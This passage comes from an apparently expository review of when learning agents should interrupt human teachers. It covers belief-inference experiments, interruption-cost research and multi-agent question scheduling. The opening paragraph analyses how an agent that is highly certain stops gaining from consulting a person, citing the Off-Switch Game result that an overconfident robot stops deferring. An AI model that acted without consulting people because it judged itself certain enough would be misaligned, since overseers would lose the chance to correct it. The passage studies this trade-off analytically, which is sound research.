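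As the agent becomes more certain, its teacher must make fewer mistakes for consulting her to be worthwhile. If the agent is 99% sure that she wants the files deleted, going ahead without permission is worth 9 and consulting her is worth $9.9-10.8e$, so consulting her is now better only if she is wrong less than about 8% of the time. If the agent is completely certain, consulting her adds nothing even if she never makes a mistake, and any chance of a mistake makes it worse than going ahead. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reaches the same conclusion for a robot that is too certain and knows that the person is irrational. It also warns that a robot can be so uncertain that it defers too often to be of much use.

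## Detecting what the teacher wrongly believes

The calculations for whether to ask or act start from given probabilities, such as an 80% chance that the teacher meant "delete". A working agent has to estimate these from what the teacher says and does, and it also has to estimate what she thinks it has understood. The case for interrupting depends first on the agent doing this well enough to notice a misunderstanding. Most of the direct evidence on this comes from small games in which a person teaches a simple rule to a learner on a screen.

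### Recovering from a mistaken key press

The virtual robot that Woodward and Wood built in 2012 shows how much an agent can learn by inference alone. The teacher saw three balls and a square robot, and had to teach the robot to place a particular ball at one of four distances from another, which makes 24 possible tasks. She could only press the space bar, to approve of something the robot was doing. The robot could light a ball to check whether it was the right one, pick it up, slide it towards another ball and, once it was sure of the task, display the word "Final".

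A press alone doesn't show what the teacher is approving, so the robot modelled her state of mind as a hidden variable with five possible values: waiting (and so not pressing), approving the ball to move, approving the ball to measure from, approving the distance, and pressing by mistake. Woodward and Wood set the chance of a mistaken press at 0.5% in every half-second step. The chance of a press approving the ball to move rose to 10% over the two seconds after the robot lit the right ball, and fell again once the light went out.

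With these figures, one press is strong evidence but doesn't settle the matter. Suppose the robot thinks each ball equally likely to be the one to move, and lights ball 1. Suppose also that a press could only mean approval of that ball or a mistake. At the peak, a press has a 10.5% chance if ball 1 is right and a 0.5% chance if either of the others is. After a press, the probability of ball 1 is

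$$\frac{0.105}{0.105+0.005+0.005}\approx 0.91$$

The robot displayed "Final" only when it was more than 98% sure of the whole task, so it would keep looking for evidence.

Three seconds into one trial, the teacher accidentally pressed the space bar while the robot was lighting a ball that had no part in the task. The robot's belief that the ball was relevant rose sharply. It picked the ball up and tried out tasks that involved it, but no further presses supported any of them. The longer the silence lasted, the more likely it became that the first press was a mistake, and at 36 seconds the robot put the ball down and started looking for another. It recovered without help, but a teacher who could speak would have said "not that one" almost at once.

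The experiment had 26 participants, of whom 22 were teachers and four operated a robot by hand. Each teacher taught the program once and a human operator once, in random order and without knowing which was which. The program and the human operators identified the task correctly in every trial. Teachers rated the program's intelligence at 8.26 out of 10 and the human operators' at 9.30, a difference that was not statistically significant.

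The program also took longer than the human operators, which Woodward and Wood attribute partly to the 98% threshold. Operators often displayed "Final" after a single press at the right distance, whereas the program always tried other distances first and waited for a second press. Neither the operators nor the program made errors, so the program's extra steps did not improve accuracy in these trials.

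This robot asked questions through its actions, but it never modelled what the teacher thought it knew. If she had wrongly believed that it already had the right ball, the robot could not have represented her mistake. An accidental press is fairly easy to detect because the teacher's later behaviour conflicts with it, but a teacher who is wrong about what the agent knows will keep acting as if she were right.

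### What teachers get wrong about a learner

Teachers misjudge what a robot has learned, and seeing its guesses can help. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang et al., 2019), 87 people taught a virtual learner to sort objects into three bins. Each person first taught a learner that gave no sign of what it had learned, then one that, before being shown each answer, moved towards the bin where it expected the object to go. In some conditions, this feedback brought the teachers' estimates of the learner's understanding much closer to its actual performance.

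When teachers had more accurate beliefs about the learner, it didn't always learn better. Its performance improved only when it had started with a strong wrong assumption, which feedback let teachers see and correct. One of the sorting rules depended on an object's shape, which some learners couldn't take into account. With feedback, teachers gave these learners more examples before realizing that the learners couldn't learn the rule.

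Huang and colleagues then tried the idea on a physical robot, which looked towards the bin it expected the teacher to choose. This was meant to prevent false beliefs about the robot, but only 9 of 17 people realized that its gaze had to do with its idea of the sorting rule. The others wrongly thought that it was watching where the object had come from, or nodding to show that it understood.

With such a display, the agent doesn't have to detect misunderstandings. For example, the office agent could show "clear = delete" beside each step it records, and the teacher could object even if the agent suspected nothing. But she has to notice the label and read it correctly.

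An agent's own questions can also mislead the teacher. *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2025) describes a learner that always says whatever will bring it the most information. If it makes the same remark twice in a row, it seems stuck. If it brings up the third pile of cards while the teacher is working on the first, it seems to have learned the wrong thing. The teacher may then go back over material the learner has already mastered. The paper also cites a doctoral thesis by Koppol, which suggests that teachers who think the learner is irrational may ignore its feedback and work through the cards in a fixed order.

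*Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, a 2020 paper, proves results for one kind of task and learner. They suggest that misjudging how fast the learner learns does far more harm than misjudging what it believed at the start. The paper proposes that the teacher decide when to stop teaching by measuring the learner's progress instead of predicting it. An agent with one chance to speak might therefore do better to say how much practice it still needs than to describe what it knew beforehand.

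Teachers can also be wrong about what an example teaches. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) had 150 people teach a virtual robot a puzzle similar to Sudoku by showing it three tokens at a time. The robot learned from features that all three tokens shared or from a feature that differed in all three. If someone meant to teach it about large tokens but showed it three small ones, it learned about small tokens instead.

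With each example, the teachers typed what they meant to teach in at most ten words, and a language model compared this with what the robot had learned. Teachers who received feedback based on the comparison scored 10.5 out of 13 on average. Those who were told only whether the robot had learned something scored 9.5, and those who received no feedback scored 8.9. The difference between the first two groups was barely significant in a one-sided test and would not have been significant in a two-sided test. The highest-scoring group reported no better understanding of how the robot learned.

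Detecting the mismatch was easy here because the teachers kept stating their intentions until they had done so 25 times or the lesson ended. An office worker who had to type a note after every step would probably stop using the agent.

### Inferring beliefs from behaviour

An agent can estimate what the teacher believes by working forwards or backwards. To work forwards, it starts from what she believed earlier and calculates how what she has since observed would change her beliefs. The office agent does this when it reasons that she heard "OK" and so thinks it understood. In *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, Brooks and Szafir (2019) point out that working forwards requires knowing her starting belief and what she noticed. They tested the backward method, in which the agent looks for a belief that would explain her actions.

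Brooks and Szafir asked 102 people online to steer an avatar across a grid while avoiding a virtual robot. The robot stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed goal or chased them, and participants knew in advance which it would do. A program had to infer which of the four behaviours each participant expected, using only the participant's moves and destination. Brooks and Szafir tuned the program on ten people's data and tested it on the other 92.

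The program was right 45.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The correct behaviour was among its top two choices 78.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the correct behaviour was in the top two, the program put it first only about 58% of the time. It mostly erred by confusing a robot that stood still with one that headed for a fixed goal, or a robot that moved randomly with one that chased. People's movements mainly showed whether they thought it was safe to pass close to the robot.

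Everyone in this experiment held true beliefs about the robot. Brooks and Szafir explained its behaviour, gave people a practice round and made them pass a one-question test, so that there would be a known right answer to score the program against. A person's moves can reveal something about her model of an agent, but the experiment doesn't show that a program can spot a mistaken model. The program also assumed that beliefs stay fixed during the encounter, whereas a lesson is meant to change them. Taking people's beliefs about the robot into account made no clear difference to the program's inferences about where they were heading.

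### A learner that looks for two biases

*What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) came much closer to testing what Woodward and Wood had proposed. In its game, a person teaches a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards into two bins. The cards differ in colour, fill, number and shape, each with three possible values. Each of the 24 possible rules uses one of these features and assigns one value to the first bin, another to the second and the third to either. For example, red cards might go in bin 1, blue cards in bin 2 and green cards in either.

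In each round the teacher places a card and the learner makes a remark. The teacher tries to end the session when she thinks the learner knows the rule. If it doesn't, the session continues until she tries again.

Callaghan and colleagues expected two biases to give teachers a false picture of the learner:

- *The representativeness heuristic* is the habit of judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles what one has in mind. A teacher with a colour rule in mind keeps placing red and blue cards, because they look like good evidence for it. If all her red cards are diamonds, though, the learner can't tell whether the rule concerns colour or shape. She overestimates what her cards have taught it.
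- *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already expects. The teacher listens for remarks about red and blue, and may make little of a remark about diamonds, although that is where the learner's doubt lies.

The learner can't observe either bias, so it keeps several models of the teacher, which differ in how much the teacher relies on resemblance in each. Each model predicts which card she will place next, and the learner gives more weight to the models that predict correctly. Each model also estimates what she thinks the learner now believes, which the learner can compare with what it actually believes.

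The learner makes two kinds of statement. A *confidence statement* begins with "I know", "I think" or "I'm unsure if" and names a feature of the rule, as in "I think the Class is Shape." The learner chooses which feature to name based on the information it hopes to gain. An *understanding statement* addresses what the teacher seems to be trying to teach. The learner always follows it with a confidence statement, and the two together make an uncertainty report. For example, the learner might say "It seems like you want me to know the Class is Shape", then warn that the class could still be fill.

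To decide when to add an understanding statement, the learner calculates a score for each feature. With only one model of the teacher, the score simplifies to

$$\text{score}=b\times\hat b\times|b-\hat b|$$

where $b$ is the learner's own belief in the feature and $\hat b$ is the belief that it thinks the teacher attributes to it. The learner speaks if the score exceeds a threshold that Callaghan and colleagues chose by trial. Some invented figures show how this works:

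| Learner's belief that the rule concerns shape | Belief it thinks the teacher attributes to it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.04 |

The score is the same whether the teacher overestimates or underestimates the learner, so the wording has to make clear which. One weakness is that a learner that is confidently wrong about the rule will tend to miss the teacher's false belief as well. In the last row, the gap between the beliefs is largest, yet the score is low because a learner that has almost ruled out shape also thinks the teacher is unlikely to be teaching it.

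Callaghan and colleagues first tested the learner on simulated teachers. By the end, it assigned 99% probability to the correct model of the teacher when the teacher was biased, and 90% when she was unbiased. But at the fifth turn it raised a false alarm, telling the unbiased teacher that she seemed to want squiggles in bin 1 when her rule put diamonds there.

### Timing and content

The main experiment compared three learners. Two statements give a teacher more information than one, so Callaghan and colleagues allowed all three learners to make two at a time:

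| Learner | When it makes two statements | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order | When its model detects a false belief | An understanding statement and a confidence statement |
| Same timing | When the second-order model would | Two confidence statements |
| Random timing | At random | Two confidence statements |

Thirty-five people took part in person. The researchers excluded three who misunderstood the task and two whose software failed, leaving 30 in the analysis. Everyone taught all three learners, in varying orders, and could earn an extra dollar by ending the session as soon as the learner knew the rule.

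The main measure was how informative each card was, relative to the best card the teacher could have placed at that point. After two statements, teachers placed more informative cards with the second-order learner than with the same-timing learner. The same model decided when both learners should make those statements, so the difference came from what the statements said. Teachers also placed more informative cards with the second-order learner than with the random-timing learner. For that comparison, the researchers left out the random-timing learner's first rounds, when highly informative cards are plentiful and the second-order learner hasn't yet had time to detect a bias.

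Why the content worked is less certain. An understanding statement tells the teacher what the learner thinks she is teaching, but in the examples it also leads into a specific rival rule, such as one about fill instead of shape. A much simpler learner could name its two most likely rules without modelling the teacher's beliefs. The experiment didn't include such a learner, so naming the rival rule may explain part of the effect.

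The evidence on timing comes from rounds in which the learners made only one statement, always a confidence statement. In those rounds, teachers placed more informative cards with the second-order and same-timing learners than with the random learner, and Callaghan and colleagues credit the timing. But the second-order and same-timing learners made single statements only when the model had detected no false belief. The comparison may therefore be between moments when teachers were doing better and moments chosen at random. If so, it supports the first premise by suggesting that the model could detect when teaching was going well, but it does not suggest that good timing improved the teaching.

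Teachers rated the second-order learner's feedback as more useful, at 3.62 compared with 3.14 for each of the others. The evidence that this learner shortened lessons is weak. Teachers placed fewer cards with it than with the same-timing learner, but the difference across all three learners was not significant. They also tended to make fewer premature attempts to end the session, but this difference was not significant either. Such attempts are the study's most direct sign that a teacher overestimates the learner, so a clear drop would have been good evidence that teachers' beliefs had become more accurate.

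There was no significant difference between the learners in session length, the teachers' confidence, or the number of cards that teachers placed after the learner already knew the rule. Those extra cards are the kind of wasted effort that an agent tries to prevent by saying "I'm clear on the export", and here a model of the teacher's beliefs made no detectable difference to it. Callaghan and colleagues think the game was too simple, since many participants found the learners equally easy to teach or couldn't tell them apart.

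Each learner had a turn to speak after every card, so none of them interrupted, and the model decided only what kind of remark to make. The experiment offers some evidence that an agent can detect when its teacher is likely to be mistaken about it, and stronger evidence that it can say something useful when the teacher is mistaken. It doesn't test whether the remark would have been worth interrupting the teacher's explanation.

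### The cost and depth of nested models

Planning ahead takes a lot of computation even before the agent models anyone's beliefs. Woodward and Wood's virtual robot planned only 2.5 seconds ahead, or five steps. If, for illustration, it had five actions to choose from at each step, each followed by a press or no press, there would be $10^5$, or 100,000, possible sequences. Planning five seconds ahead would make ten billion. In an I-POMDP, each level of nesting multiplies the work again.

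Woodward and Wood suggested sampling, in which the agent would follow only some of the possible futures, favouring likely observations and actions that had worked well before. They cited sampling methods that handled large numbers of states and nested models, but knew of none that handled plans branching over many steps.

Callaghan and colleagues' learner updates its nested beliefs after every card but doesn't plan by searching through what it and the teacher might do next. Skipping that search avoids the most computationally demanding part, and the method was practical enough for live lessons. The updates still require more computation as rules and teacher models multiply, and the researchers say this complexity must be reduced before the method can handle harder tasks.

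A learner that doesn't plan can't work out whether speaking will improve the teacher's next move, so it has to rely on the score instead. This is risky because a large difference in beliefs can have no effect on what anyone does, as with Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee's robots. The shortcut is sensible in the card game because the teacher chooses each card according to what she thinks the learner still needs.

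The card game, like the misunderstanding about the folder, needs two levels of nesting. Callaghan and colleagues didn't test a learner with one level, because it would have behaved like a learner with none. One level adds only the teacher's belief about the rule, and she already knows the rule. Brooks and Szafir cite research by de Weerd and colleagues on competitive games, in which a second level brought some benefit and further levels brought less and less. Teaching is cooperative, so the same pattern may not hold.

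More elaborate models of the teacher can also make an agent perform worse. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares a robot that takes a person's behaviour at face value with one that assumes she is choosing her actions to teach it. The second robot did worse, even with people who were trying to teach, and even though the researchers had fitted its model of them to human data and the model predicted behaviour fairly well. Their explanation, for which they found some support, is that people differ in how much they act as teachers, and these differences hurt the second robot's performance more.

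### Teachers who don't fit the model

Woodward and Wood set their robot's probabilities by intuition, including the 0.5% for a mistaken press. They planned to fit them later to records of people teaching robots that other people controlled. Parekh, Bramblett and colleagues (2024), in *Using High-Level Patterns to Estimate How Humans Predict a Robot will Behave*, show how data can replace some of this intuition. Their program compresses recordings of a robot's movements into a few broad patterns, such as merging left or heading for a goal. They assume that people predict the robot's behavior by recognizing one of these patterns.

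In their test, 22 people watched short clips and predicted the robot's next three moves. Their predictions were closer to the program's than to those of a standard method that doesn't sort behaviour into a small set of patterns. This is a reason to keep the office agent's model of the teacher coarse, since she probably thinks "it's got the export" rather than "it's 83% sure of the export". Parekh and colleagues haven't yet used these estimates to choose what the robot should do, and predicting movements is much simpler than predicting what someone thinks an agent has understood.

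Callaghan and colleagues respond to the objection that teachers aren't rational by including the irrationality in the model. In their 2025 outline, they planned to have the learner estimate how rationally the teacher interprets its remarks, on a scale from perfectly rational to perfectly irrational. The learner would also estimate how rational the teacher thinks it is. The 2026 experiment used the two specific biases instead, which has the advantage that each bias suggests what the learner should say.

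However, a learner can only recognize explanations on its list. Someone who places all the red cards first because she likes to be tidy will look much like someone who thinks red cards are the best evidence. In the card game this hardly matters, because both teachers need to hear that the rule could still concern shape. But in the office, a teacher might repeat the export steps because she thinks the agent missed them, or because a new colleague is listening. The agent should reassure her in the first case and stay quiet in the second.

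The office agent also has nothing like a complete list of 24 rules. Before it could calculate what the teacher thinks it knows, it would have to work out which parts of her routine she might have a view about. A language model could suggest some, as REVOIR's model suggests five things a user might mean, but the agent would then depend on both those suggestions and its estimates of how likely each one is. The agent could instead ask her what she thinks it has learned so far. Brooks and Szafir considered asking people directly and judged it intrusive and possibly inefficient, since the agent would have to interrupt her just to find out whether an interruption was needed.

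## What an interruption costs the teacher

The calculations so far treat the cost of asking as a single number, $c$, which the designer makes up. To replace $c$ with a measurement, a designer needs to know what the teacher loses:

- the time she takes to read or hear the question and answer it;
- the time she takes to return to what she was doing, and the mistakes she makes as she does so;
- whatever she would have taught next if the agent had stayed quiet;
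- some of her control over the lesson;
- the care she takes over her answers, if questions come so often that she stops thinking about them.

One question hardly affects the teacher's control or how carefully she answers, but thirty might. If the agent assigns the same penalty to every question, that penalty will therefore probably be too low for the thirtieth. Careless answers also make asking less useful, because they are less likely to resolve the misunderstanding.

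### Getting back to the task

Even a short interruption can make people lose their place. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, 2014), people did a task whose steps had to follow a fixed order. Interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled the rate at which they went on to the wrong step. Interruptions of 2.8 seconds, about as long as one step of the task, doubled it. Other kinds of error did not increase overall.

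An office worker might need about that long to hear "Archive or delete?" and reply. If she then loses her place and skips a step of the ledger export, the agent learns the routine without that step. A person working alone may notice such a mistake when something fails, but the agent has no way of recognizing it.

The effect on speed is less clear. *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) reports that people finished interrupted tasks in less time than uninterrupted ones, with no difference in quality. They seemed to compensate by working faster, and they reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort. In contrast, *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010) reports longer times and no effect on stress. *A Method, System, and Tools for Intelligent Interruption Management* (Adamczyk, Iqbal and Bailey, 2005) describes interruptions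 as typically harming speed, accuracy and mood.

The length of a lesson is therefore a poor measure of how much questions burden the teacher. If teachers respond as Mark and colleagues' participants did, a designer who only timed the lessons would conclude that interruptions helped. Mark and colleagues also tested whether the context of an interruption matters and found that it didn't, so a designer can't assume a question is harmless just because it concerns the lesson.

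The timing of an interruption seems to matter. In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) showed 25 people videos of someone working at a computer and asked them to note where one step ended and the next began. From their answers, the researchers predicted that the best moments to interrupt would fall between steps that most viewers recognized, and the worst in the middle of steps that viewers divided up differently.

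They then had 16 students correct a document, summarize a video clip and search the web for a publication, four times each. In three of the four rounds, a news story filled the screen and the student had to pick a headline for it. The story appeared at a predicted best moment, a predicted worst moment or a random one. In the correction task, for example, the predicted best moment was just after a correction and the predicted worst was halfway through one.

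Students rated their annoyance 56% lower when interrupted at the best moment than at the worst, and 43% lower than at a random moment. They also rated the interruption at the best moment 43% more respectful of their work than the one at the worst. Timing made no significant difference to how well they thought they had performed. The sample was small, and the interruption was a news quiz unrelated to the task, but the difference in annoyance is large given that waiting for a better moment might take only seconds.

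These results suggest that an agent should often wait until the teacher has finished explaining a step, not just a sentence. However, Adamczyk and Bailey learned where the steps were by asking people who understood the tasks, and an experimenter watched each student's screen to trigger the interruption. An agent that is still learning a routine may not know where a step ends, so it would have to rely on the teacher's pauses or on phrases such as "and once that's done".

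Waiting for the right moment is especially useful near the start of a task. Cutrell, Czerwinski and Horvitz found that instant messages arriving early in a search were more likely to make people forget what they were searching for.

### A cost for each state of attention

An agent usually can't be sure what the teacher is doing, so it has to average over the possibilities. Horvitz and Apacible (2003), in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, call the result the *expected cost of interruption*. If $A_j$ is a state of attention, such as concentrating alone or talking to a colleague, $E$ is what the computer has observed, and $u(D_i,A_j)$ is the cost of disruption $D_i$ in that state, then

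$$\mathrm{ECI}(D_i)=\sum_j \Pr(A_j\mid E)\,u(D_i,A_j)$$

Suppose the office agent can ask about the folder aloud or leave a note in the margin of the screen. With invented costs, on the same scale as before, the calculation looks like this:

| What the teacher may be doing | Probability | Cost of asking aloud | Cost of a note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a step | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Pausing between steps | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 |
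| Talking to a colleague | 0.1 | 6 | 0.5 |
| **Expected cost** | | **2.5** | **0.38** |

A reliable answer about the folder was worth 4.8 points. Asking the teacher aloud immediately would gain a net 2.3 points, while waiting until the agent was certain she had paused would gain 3.8. A note would disturb her less, but she may not read it. If an unread note gains nothing, leaving a note is better than asking aloud immediately only if she is at least 56% likely to read and answer it.

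Horvitz and Apacible estimated the cost of interruptions by asking people how many dollars they would pay to avoid each kind of disruption in each state. They recorded people working in their offices, then had them watch the videos and mark when an interruption would have had a low, medium or high cost. A program learned to predict these labels from the person's computer use, calendar, head direction and the sound of conversation.

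For one person, the program identified the right level 73% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the most common level. For another, it was right 64% of the time, compared with 37%. These results probably overstate the program's accuracy, because Horvitz and Apacible cut five hours of video into two-second pieces and tested the program on pieces chosen at random. It had usually trained on pieces from a few seconds before or after each test piece, when the person's state was nearly always the same.

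The program also learned habits that didn't carry over to other people. When trained on one of these two people and tested on the other, it was right only 28% or 32% of the time, which is worse than always guessing the most common level. A program trained on three people together did much better, at 55% and 66%. An agent with a new teacher would therefore do better starting with data from many people than with a model of one colleague.

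*BusyBody* (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, 2004) simplified the method so that people could train it while they worked. A small window occasionally appeared with two buttons, "Busy" and "Not Busy". One participant put the cost of an interruption at one dollar when busy and nothing when free, so a 30% chance of being busy gave an expected cost of 30 cents. After several weeks, the program predicted four people's answers with 70% to 87% accuracy. These figures are hard to judge without knowing how often each person was busy, since a program that always predicted "Busy" would be 85% accurate for someone who was busy 85% of the time.

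BusyBody had to interrupt people to learn when not to interrupt them. Participants found this "somewhat annoying", although they seemed to stay friendly towards the program. An agent using this method would ask its teacher about her attention as well as her work.

Because the formula is applied to each interruption separately, the twelfth question of the morning has the same expected cost as the first unless the state includes the number of earlier questions. A designer could include this count, but would then need to know how people's tolerance changes over a lesson.

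### A robot that kept asking

Two experiments with the humanoid robot Simon give some idea of how teachers react to repeated questions. Simon's learning method is long out of date, but the experiments are still useful evidence about the people who taught it.

In the larger one, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, had 24 people teach Simon to recognize simple pictures made of two coloured paper shapes. In a "house", for instance, a pink triangle sat on top of a square. The teacher could say that a pair was a house, say that it wasn't, or test the robot by asking. Simon could ask her to swap one of the two shapes for another, to see an example it would learn from. Everyone taught it under four conditions:

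| Condition | When Simon asked for an example |
|---|---|
| No questions | Never |
| Constant questions | After every example that the teacher labelled |
| Occasional questions | After an example that taught it nothing, or when over 80% of possible examples would teach it nothing |
| Questions by invitation | Only after the teacher said, "Do you have any questions?" |

Without questions, only six of the 24 teachers taught the picture exactly. Cakmak and colleagues found that Simon learned significantly better in all three conditions with questions, with no significant difference among the three. Asking after every example therefore brought no detectable benefit over waiting for an invitation. Some of the improvement with questions may have come from practice or an easier picture, because the condition without questions always came first and each condition used a different picture.

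Questions didn't significantly shorten the lessons. Teachers overestimated how much the robot had learned when it asked no questions, and stopped too early, but underestimated it when the robot did ask, and kept teaching after it had finished learning. An agent that asks when it is unsure should also tell the teacher when it is no longer unsure, as it does in the first half of an uncertainty report.

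Constant questions took control away from teachers. On a scale from 1 (the teacher had complete control) to 7 (Simon did), teachers rated constant questions 4.46 on average, significantly higher than any other condition. Some felt bombarded or said that they played only a minor part. Occasional questions could be confusing because they seemed to come at random. When they had to choose, two-thirds of teachers preferred inviting questions to getting occasional ones.

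Teachers answered a larger share of the constant questions than of the others, the opposite of what Cakmak and colleagues expected. Many of the questions they declined in the occasional condition would have taught Simon nothing, because it could ask for only one shape to change at a time and sometimes needed a useless example to reach a useful one. Cakmak and colleagues also suggest that teachers who had been in charge from the start were reluctant to let Simon lead later. If so, an agent that stays silent for most of a lesson may find it harder to get answers when it does ask.

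Because of Simon's limits, a question could also take the place of better teaching. A teacher could change both shapes at once, which sometimes gave a more informative example than the one Simon requested. It is unclear how often this happened. The number of examples that taught Simon nothing was about the same in all four conditions, so questions did not noticeably change the amount of wasted teaching.

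*Transparent Active Learning for Robots* (Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz, 2010) describes the earlier experiment, a pilot with nine people and no statistically significant results. Its value lies in what the teachers said. Only two of the seven who saw Simon's requests understood them. One followed the requests and no longer kept track of what the robot still had to learn. When the requests stopped, he grew sceptical and tested it repeatedly. The other said he wanted to "disobey" the robot and sometimes "gave in" out of "pity". But the two people whose robot made no requests felt it took too little part. They wished it could ask questions, or that they could ask it what it didn't understand.

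These experiments give little evidence that frequent questions make people answer without thinking. One of the 24 teachers in the larger experiment said that constant questions made teaching "really easy because I didn't have to think", but she meant this as praise, and the robot learned as well in that condition as in the others with questions. A teacher who remembers what counts as a house can label a pair of paper shapes correctly without following the robot's progress. A request to delete 212 files is different, because the teacher has to think about what is in them. If she has approved the last 20 requests without reading them, she may approve this one without reading it too.

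### The attention that silence takes

An agent that never interrupts can still take up its teacher's attention, because she has to watch it to find out when it needs help. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studies this in a setting where a learner improves by trial and error and a more experienced teacher can advise it on what to do next. In earlier methods, the teacher chose when to give advice, which assumed she was always watching.

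Amir and colleagues had the learner and the teacher decide together when the teacher should give advice, so the teacher no longer had to monitor the learner constantly. This took less of the teacher's attention than having the teacher choose alone, and the learner improved about as much. In their formal setting, one agent advises another, so they measured how much attention teaching required, not how tired or annoyed a person felt.

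The disruption a question causes should be weighed against the time the teacher would otherwise spend watching the agent. If an office worker trusts the agent to speak up when it is unsure, she can read her email while it exports the ledger. If she doesn't trust it, she has to watch it and saves no time. She is worse off than if she had watched when she trusts the agent and it is confidently wrong.

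### One person and several agents

The office worker may have other agents working for her, each with its own questions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, October 2026) models this situation. Each agent has one task and lacks one piece of information the task requires. In each period, it can search existing records for the information, do other parts of the task that don't depend on it, or wait. It can also send the person a question.

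The person is free in each period with probability $a$, and answers at most one question at a time. Until she answers, the agent can keep working or searching, and it withdraws the question if it finds the information itself. Each period of delay has a cost, $w$, and so does each search. Wang and colleagues also separate the cost of notifying the person from the cost of her answer, so if the agent withdraws a question before she answers, only the notification cost applies.

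Suppose an agent has finished everything else and has already sent its question. The person isn't free at the moment. Another search is worthwhile if

$$q_n\left(c_{\text{answer}}+\frac{w}{a}\right)>c_{\text{search}}$$

where $q_n$ is the chance that a search succeeds after $n$ have failed. The bracket contains what a successful search would save, which is the person's effort in answering and the expected wait of $1/a$ periods for her to become free.

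In the office, the agent might search old emails to see how the teacher cleared the folder in previous months. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the emails contain the answer, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search then has a 30% chance of success. After each failure, the answer is less likely to be there, so the chance falls to 21% for the second search and 14% for the third. If $w$ and the cost of an answer are both 1, the cost of a search is 0.1, and the teacher is free half the time, the agent should keep searching as long as the chance exceeds 3.3%, so it should give up after five failures.

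When the agent should send the question depends on the cost of the notification. Using the same figures, Wang and colleagues calculate that the agent should ask immediately if a notification costs 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it costs 3, and after three failed searches if it costs 8.

Having other work to do can make it right to ask sooner. One might expect the reverse, since a busy agent has less need of an immediate answer. Suppose now that a single search settles whether the records contain the information, with a 50% chance that they do, and that a notification costs 1. The expected total costs under Wang and colleagues' model are:

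| Agent's remaining work | Search first, and ask if that fails | Ask now, and search if she isn't free |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period's worth | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with nothing else to do can use the time to search. An agent with work left has to delay that work to search, but could keep working while the teacher answers a question. Asking first raises the teacher's chance of having to answer from 50% to 75% but lowers the total cost. Wang and colleagues conclude that the number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it uses someone's attention.

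With several agents, the question she should answer first depends on all the others. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the person is always free and three agents have only their missing information left to find:

| Agent | Cost of each period's delay | Chance of finding the answer itself |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, she should answer A first because it is more urgent. The expected total cost is then 6.10, compared with 6.14 if she answers B first. When C joins them, she should answer B first, which gives a total of 7.36 instead of 7.65. While she answers B, A will probably find its own answer, which leaves her free for C. Nothing about A or B has changed, so no urgency score based on each task alone could order them correctly both times.

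Wang and colleagues propose that a central controller penalize each question for the delay it causes other agents. For every pair of tasks that share a person, the controller finds the best plan and calculates how much smaller the total loss would be if each task had its own person. That difference is the penalty for sharing. For example, suppose the person is free half the time and two agents depend entirely on her, one losing 4 for each period of delay and the other losing 1. The less urgent agent waits two extra periods on average, so the penalty is 2.

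In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, this method came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average. It cost 18% less than always asking and 29% less than a rule under which each agent finished its other work, searched once and then asked. Most of the improvement came from balancing searching against asking within each task, and a version that did only this, ignoring the other agents, cost about 1% more than the full method. Accounting for the other agents mattered more as the number of tasks grew, and with 48 tasks it reduced the cost by 12%.

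Wang and colleagues also had language-model agents choose suppliers in sets of four tasks, with a program standing in for the person. When the simulated person was free a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, the full method cost 11% less than the version that ignored the other agents. The saving varied widely across the ten sets (standard deviation 27%), although Wang and colleagues' model predicted an average saving close to 11%. When the simulated person was always free and searching was expensive, both versions asked every question and cost the same.

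The model assumes that a notification disrupts the teacher equally whether she is resting or halfway through a sentence, that she never loses her place, and that her hundredth answer is as accurate as her first. It also doesn't let the agents act on a guess and wait for a correction. A fuller model would combine the price of sharing her with Horvitz and Apacible's expected cost, since both the other agents' questions and her current activity affect whether it is a good time to ask.

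### Gaze and gesture

A robot can show what it expects without stopping the lesson. Huang and colleagues' robot did this with its gaze, and nine of its 17 teachers understood it. In their sorting task, some objects belonged in the nearest bin and others in the bin with the same shape, but the robot began with a strong belief that everything belonged in the nearest one.

When the robot used its gaze, the nine teachers who understood it gave more examples of sorting by shape, and the robot learned better than it had without the gaze. Neither change occurred among the other eight. All 17 had already taught the robot once without the gaze, but if practice explained the improvement, both groups should have improved. The gaze made no significant difference to the total number of examples people gave.

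The robot also turned its head more slowly when it was less confident, but almost nobody noticed. An attentive teacher could therefore learn from its gaze what it had guessed but not how sure it was, whereas she would learn both from an uncertainty report.

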